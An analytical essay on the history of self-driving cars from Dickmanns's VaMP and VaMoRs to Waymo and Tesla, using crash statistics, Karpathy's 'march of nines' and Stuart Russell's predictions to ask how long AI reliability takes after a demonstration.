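Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and his rule of thumb is that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

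If he is right, a team that has taken five years to reach 90% should not expect to finish the remaining 10% in a few months. His claim fits Russell's view that most of the work comes after the demonstration, and makes that view more precise. But it is an engineer's impression, and testing it would require a record of both failures and effort over many years, while Waymo publishes only the failures.

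Waymo's crash figures show no steady improvement so far. When Waymo had driven about 22 million miles, it reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The reduction was 82% at about 170 million miles, and it was still 82% at 220 million and 271 million. If each added nine of reliability means a tenfold drop in crashes, going from 73% to 82% is a gain of less than a fifth of a nine. The figures are running totals for a changing set of cities, so they would hide some recent improvement, but a tenfold drop in crashes over the last 100 million miles would have shown up. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 95%, but with only about three such crashes in the record, that could be chance.

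Part of the reason may be other drivers. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have, and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but better software can prevent only some of the crashes in which another driver hits its car from behind. Crash rates could therefore level off even as the driving itself gains more nines of reliability.

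Karpathy's rule also applies only to building a reliable car. Proving that the car is reliable takes ten times as many miles without a failure for each additional nine. At 30 mph, it takes about 2.5 million miles to establish eight nines per second, 25 million to establish nine, and 250 million to establish ten.

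## Why it took decades, and what that says about forecasts

### From 1995 to 2026

Dickmanns's group drove VaMP to Denmark in 1995 partly to find out where it failed, and used the failures to draw up a list of improvements. Dickmanns mentions a colour camera, a viewing range of 250 to 300 metres, and software that could detect its own errors and recover from them. A company that wanted to sell a self-driving car might have spent the next ten years on that list, but the cooperation with Daimler-Benz ended in 1996, and the group's next large project, with American partners, was military. In that project, the group taught vehicles to turn onto unmarked side roads, drive across country and go round ditches. VaMP became a test car for a kind of cruise control in which radar and cameras kept the distance to the vehicle in front while the driver steered.

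Other groups kept demonstrating self-driving vehicles. In 1998 the Italian project ARGO drove a car 2,000 km in ordinary traffic with two black-and-white cameras and a Pentium PC, according to Singularity Weblog's *Exponential Technology and the Self-Driving Car*. In the United States, the military project ended in successful trials. Dickmanns says these helped persuade Congress to set a goal in 2001 that a third of new ground combat vehicles should be able to drive themselves by 2015. The army came nowhere near that goal. Russell never named anyone who had inferred a date from a demonstration. Although a goal is not quite a forecast, this one is about as good an example as he could have found.

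DARPA then offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross a stretch of desert by itself. No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004, and a Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun won the second a year later. Dickmanns points out that the organisers supplied closely spaced GPS waypoints along a route without ditches, so the vehicles mainly had to follow the points and avoid obstacles. DARPA held the Urban Challenge of 2007 on an abandoned air force base, where the robot cars shared the roads with each other and professional drivers but no pedestrians. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on Stanford's entry and later became Waymo's chief technology officer, recalls it in *Dmitri Dolgov*, another episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, as a "very rudimentary version" of a self-driving car that nevertheless started the industry.

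Thrun co-founded Google's own self-driving project in 2009, and Google turned it into Waymo in 2016. The public could ride in Waymo's driverless cars near Phoenix from October 2020. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

Dickmanns started on the Autobahn because it was the simplest road for a computer to see, but Waymo carried passengers on Californian city streets for years before it offered them freeway trips in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company went on to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. A simple road makes a demonstration easier, but a mistake at 100 km/h is more likely to kill someone than one at city speeds.

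Waymo has had to withdraw from freeways twice. After its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, California restricted them, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide until late July while it made corrections. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. In the city, another car tried to drive around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November, and Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

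Other companies have driverless cars too. In China, Baidu has charged for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2022, at first in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Tesla's fleet in Austin appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026 (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*), but it had only about two dozen cars (Lambert 2026, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*). In September Tesla reported its first million unsupervised miles (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Even with no injury crashes, a million miles would show with 95% confidence only that Tesla's injury-crash rate was below three per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates.

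### What held it up

Russell attributes the delay to rare situations. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a car can follow a white line all the way across the country, and that the difficulty is "the weird stuff that happens", such as a little girl riding her bicycle the wrong way round a traffic circle. He also told Ford about roadworks, where a car that followed the old lane markers would drive "straight into a wall". VaMP in 1995 and Waymo in 2026 both failed at roadworks. They are uncommon on any one mile of road, but a fleet that drives millions of miles will meet them constantly, in many variations.

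For the 1990s, however, Russell blamed weak perception, which had held back his group at Berkeley. A program that loses track of ordinary cars fails long before it encounters anything unusual. The two explanations apply to different periods, because developers discover that they have no plan for the girl on the bicycle only once their software reliably detects bicycles.

Slow computers were part of the trouble with perception, and Dickmanns had allowed for them from the start. He writes that in the mid-1970s he noted that microprocessors became ten times as powerful every four to five years, and expected a millionfold increase within two to three decades. He thought that would be enough for computers to interpret video as fast as a camera delivered it. A millionfold increase is six tenfold steps, which would take 24 to 30 years and end somewhere between 1999 and 2005. The forecast was good,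 since in 2001 his American partners had a system that processed complete stereo images in real time, although its computer took up about 30 litres.

Yet the first public driverless service was still 19 years away. A computer can process every picture in time and still fail to recognise what is in it. In *Vision for Ground Vehicles, History and prospects* (2002), Dickmanns still expected processor speed to govern progress in the near future, and wrote that computers had by then demonstrated all the basic tasks of driving. Both statements may have been true, but neither covered how often the computers failed.

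Better recognition came from neural networks with many layers. Russell told Ford that the main ideas behind them dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s, but that researchers "just weren't using them properly" until they had large datasets and much faster hardware. If so, limited computing power delayed self-driving cars twice, first by restricting how much of an image a program could process, and later by restricting how much a network could learn from images.

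Research policy and funding also contributed to the delay. As Dickmanns understood German research policy, industry was to work a few years ahead, applied research institutes up to ten, and universities further still. He chose computer vision for vehicles partly because it was long-term enough for a university. Under that policy, nobody was responsible for turning a working prototype into a product over fifteen years. Changing Lanes' *German Carmakers Have Surrendered the Future* attributes the loss of Germany's lead to a lack of "commercial pull". *Meet the early pioneers who shaped the future of today's self-driving cars* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2026) adds that venture capital and government money were easier to find in the United States.

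Daimler's departure probably delayed self-driving cars less than it seems to have. If the partners had continued in 1996, they would still have lacked the computers and data that later made recognition reliable, though they might have had a list of rare situations ready by the time both became available. They would also have had to keep rebuilding the system. Dickmanns records that transputer development stopped in the early 1990s and that the Motorola chips the group used next had no compatible successor, so it had to change processors again.

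All this makes "thirty years" a weaker measure of how long reliability takes. VaMoRs's drive in 1987 and the opening of Waymo's driverless service in 2020 are 33 years apart, but Google's project accounts for only the last 11. Before 2009, most of the work went into new abilities, such as overtaking, crossing open country and driving round a mock town. The Odense trip was a serious attempt to measure failures, but the team then moved on to other problems. Eleven years is much less than thirty, but it is still a long time for a rich company with many of the field's best engineers, so Russell's point still holds.

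### Russell's predictions

In 2018, Russell told Ford that people might be able to order a driverless car in Manhattan in five years, with luck, but that it could well take longer. By the end of 2023 they still couldn't, though people in Phoenix and San Francisco could. Russell was right, but he had hedged enough that only a very early success could have proved him wrong. Ford's usual answer was 10 to 15 years, or 2028 to 2033.

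Russell's warning that self-driving might be AI's flagship failure has not come true in the way he feared. The closest case was the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The failure was very visible, but no AI winter followed. By then, AI investors were focused mostly on chatbots, and Waymo continued to operate its cars.

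Russell was more accurate about how the cars would work. Google's first system, as he described it, used machine vision to list the cars, pedestrians and signs around the vehicle, then applied hand-written rules to that list. Every day the engineers met a situation that the rules did not cover and added a new rule. He told Ford that there was "probably no possibility" of such a design ever working in the long run. He objected to relying on a list of rules that would never be complete, though he thought that many ordinary situations needed rules, such as one to wait for someone who is overtaking on the inside.

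McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* associates rule-based systems with the first generation of the technology. Newer designs combine vision models with training by imitation or by trial and error. Some use one model for everything from perception to control, while others train several models together. The industry has moved away from rules, as Russell expected.

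He also claimed that a network trained end to end, straight from camera images to steering and pedals, would not be enough either. A car would need look-ahead. Instead of following a rule for each position, a chess program works out what could follow from each possible move, evaluates the outcomes and picks the best. This is harder on the road because the program must also infer what other people want. A driver whose indicator is flashing may be about to turn left, may have forgotten to switch it off, or may be drunk. Other drivers also react to what the car does, so two vehicles can hesitate over who goes first where a slip road joins a freeway.

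Russell's Berkeley colleague Anca Dragan had treated such encounters as games and let a program solve them. When nobody would move at a stop sign, her car sometimes backed up a little to signal the others to go, which no one had taught it to do. Russell expected driving to resemble Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo could play at a professional level while looking only one move ahead but played far better when it searched further.

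Whether he was right depends on what counts as look-ahead. Waymo said in December 2025 that its learned models predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car, and that a separate onboard check examines the chosen path. That is look-ahead in Russell's sense, though the predictions come more from training than from a search like a chess program's. Tesla relies more heavily on a single end-to-end network and has driven a tiny fraction of Waymo's driverless miles. This seems to favour Russell, but Tesla also uses cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo has, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters. A large network may also learn to anticipate other drivers without being programmed to, and the two approaches are less distinct in present systems than Russell made them in 2018.

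### Where the lesson applies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has also used Dickmanns's early drives to argue that deploying a technology after a demonstration takes much longer than people imagine. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he observed that nearly every successful use of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or is in a setting where mistakes do little harm. A driverless taxi has to operate without a person in the loop, and its mistakes can do serious harm.

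A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a car completes 99% of its trips without a serious failure, and that the trips are independent. The chance that it completes 300 in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Suppose a program that attempts a mathematical proof fails 99% of the time but has a checker that never accepts a wrong proof. The chance that it fails 300 times in a row is the same 5%, so 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. That makes the program extremely useful, even though a car that is right 99% of the time is too dangerous to ride in.

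Mathematics in 2026 looked like the second case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The count leaves out failed attempts, but they hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true. Anyone who applied Russell's lesson from driving to the first few AI proofs would have expected a long wait and been badly wrong.

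The history of driving shows the same contrast. In 2002, eight years after the drives near Paris, Dickmanns wrote that the first products were coming onto the market. These must have been aids for a driver who stayed in charge. Cars without a driver came 26 years after the Paris drives. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot lies in between, because the driver may look away on some stretches of motorway while the car takes full responsibility. *Tired of traffic jams?* (Hetzner, 2021) reported that the company hoped to launch it that autumn. Its approved top speed in Germany has since risen to 95 km/h, slightly below the 96 km/h that VaMoRs reached in 1987.

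Waymo calls the idea that a supervised product will gradually turn into an unsupervised one a "false summit", according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since this is Tesla's strategy. Elon Musk said in December 2026 that he was 99% confident Tesla's unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth the next year. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that Musk became more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel.

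When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy in 2025, he questioned whether driving was a good guide to AI in general. He suggested that developers of self-driving cars had to build basic perception almost from nothing, whereas newer systems start with a broad understanding of the world. Karpathy doubted that they got this understanding without extra work. He also thought that important software resembles driving, because one mistake can expose the private data of millions of people. They were partly talking about different things, since a better starting point helps developers reach a good demonstration sooner, while the harm mistakes can do determines how much work remains afterwards.

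Measuring reliability helps forecasters more than watching demonstrations, but only if they choose the right measure. Edwin Olson, a Michigan professor who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, plotted how far cars could drive before a person had to intervene. The distance was doubling every year, which adds a nine of reliability about every 3.3 years. Olson set human performance at 100 million miles, and his trend did not reach that level until well into the 2030s, according to New Electronics. Waymo has already had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271 million miles, or one in 90 million. Olson counted every intervention, however brief, and most interventions do not prevent a serious crash. His trend may therefore have been accurate and still have predicted safe driverless cars too late.

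Russell knew that experts can also be too pessimistic. Later in the same podcast, he described a speech on 11 September 1933 in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about it the next morning and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron carries no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and if each reaction releases more neutrons, the process can sustain itself. Szilard patented a reactor in 1934.

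Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but knew of no element that would sustain one, and researchers in Germany did not discover the fission of uranium until 1938. The first reactor ran in 1942, and the first bombs followed in 1945. It still took only twelve years to get from an undemonstrated idea to a working weapon, though a government at war paid for the last part of the work. VaMoRs was already a working prototype, but it had no such backer.

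Russell used the example of Rutherford to warn people who were sure that superhuman AI would never come, and that of Dickmanns to warn people who thought self-driving cars had nearly arrived. The two warnings are compatible because a missing idea can come suddenly, while making a system reliable enough takes gradual work. He guessed that superhuman AI needed about half a dozen breakthroughs on the scale of Szilard's. In 2018 he said it would probably take longer than 40 to 50 years, the range he gave as AI researchers' median estimate.
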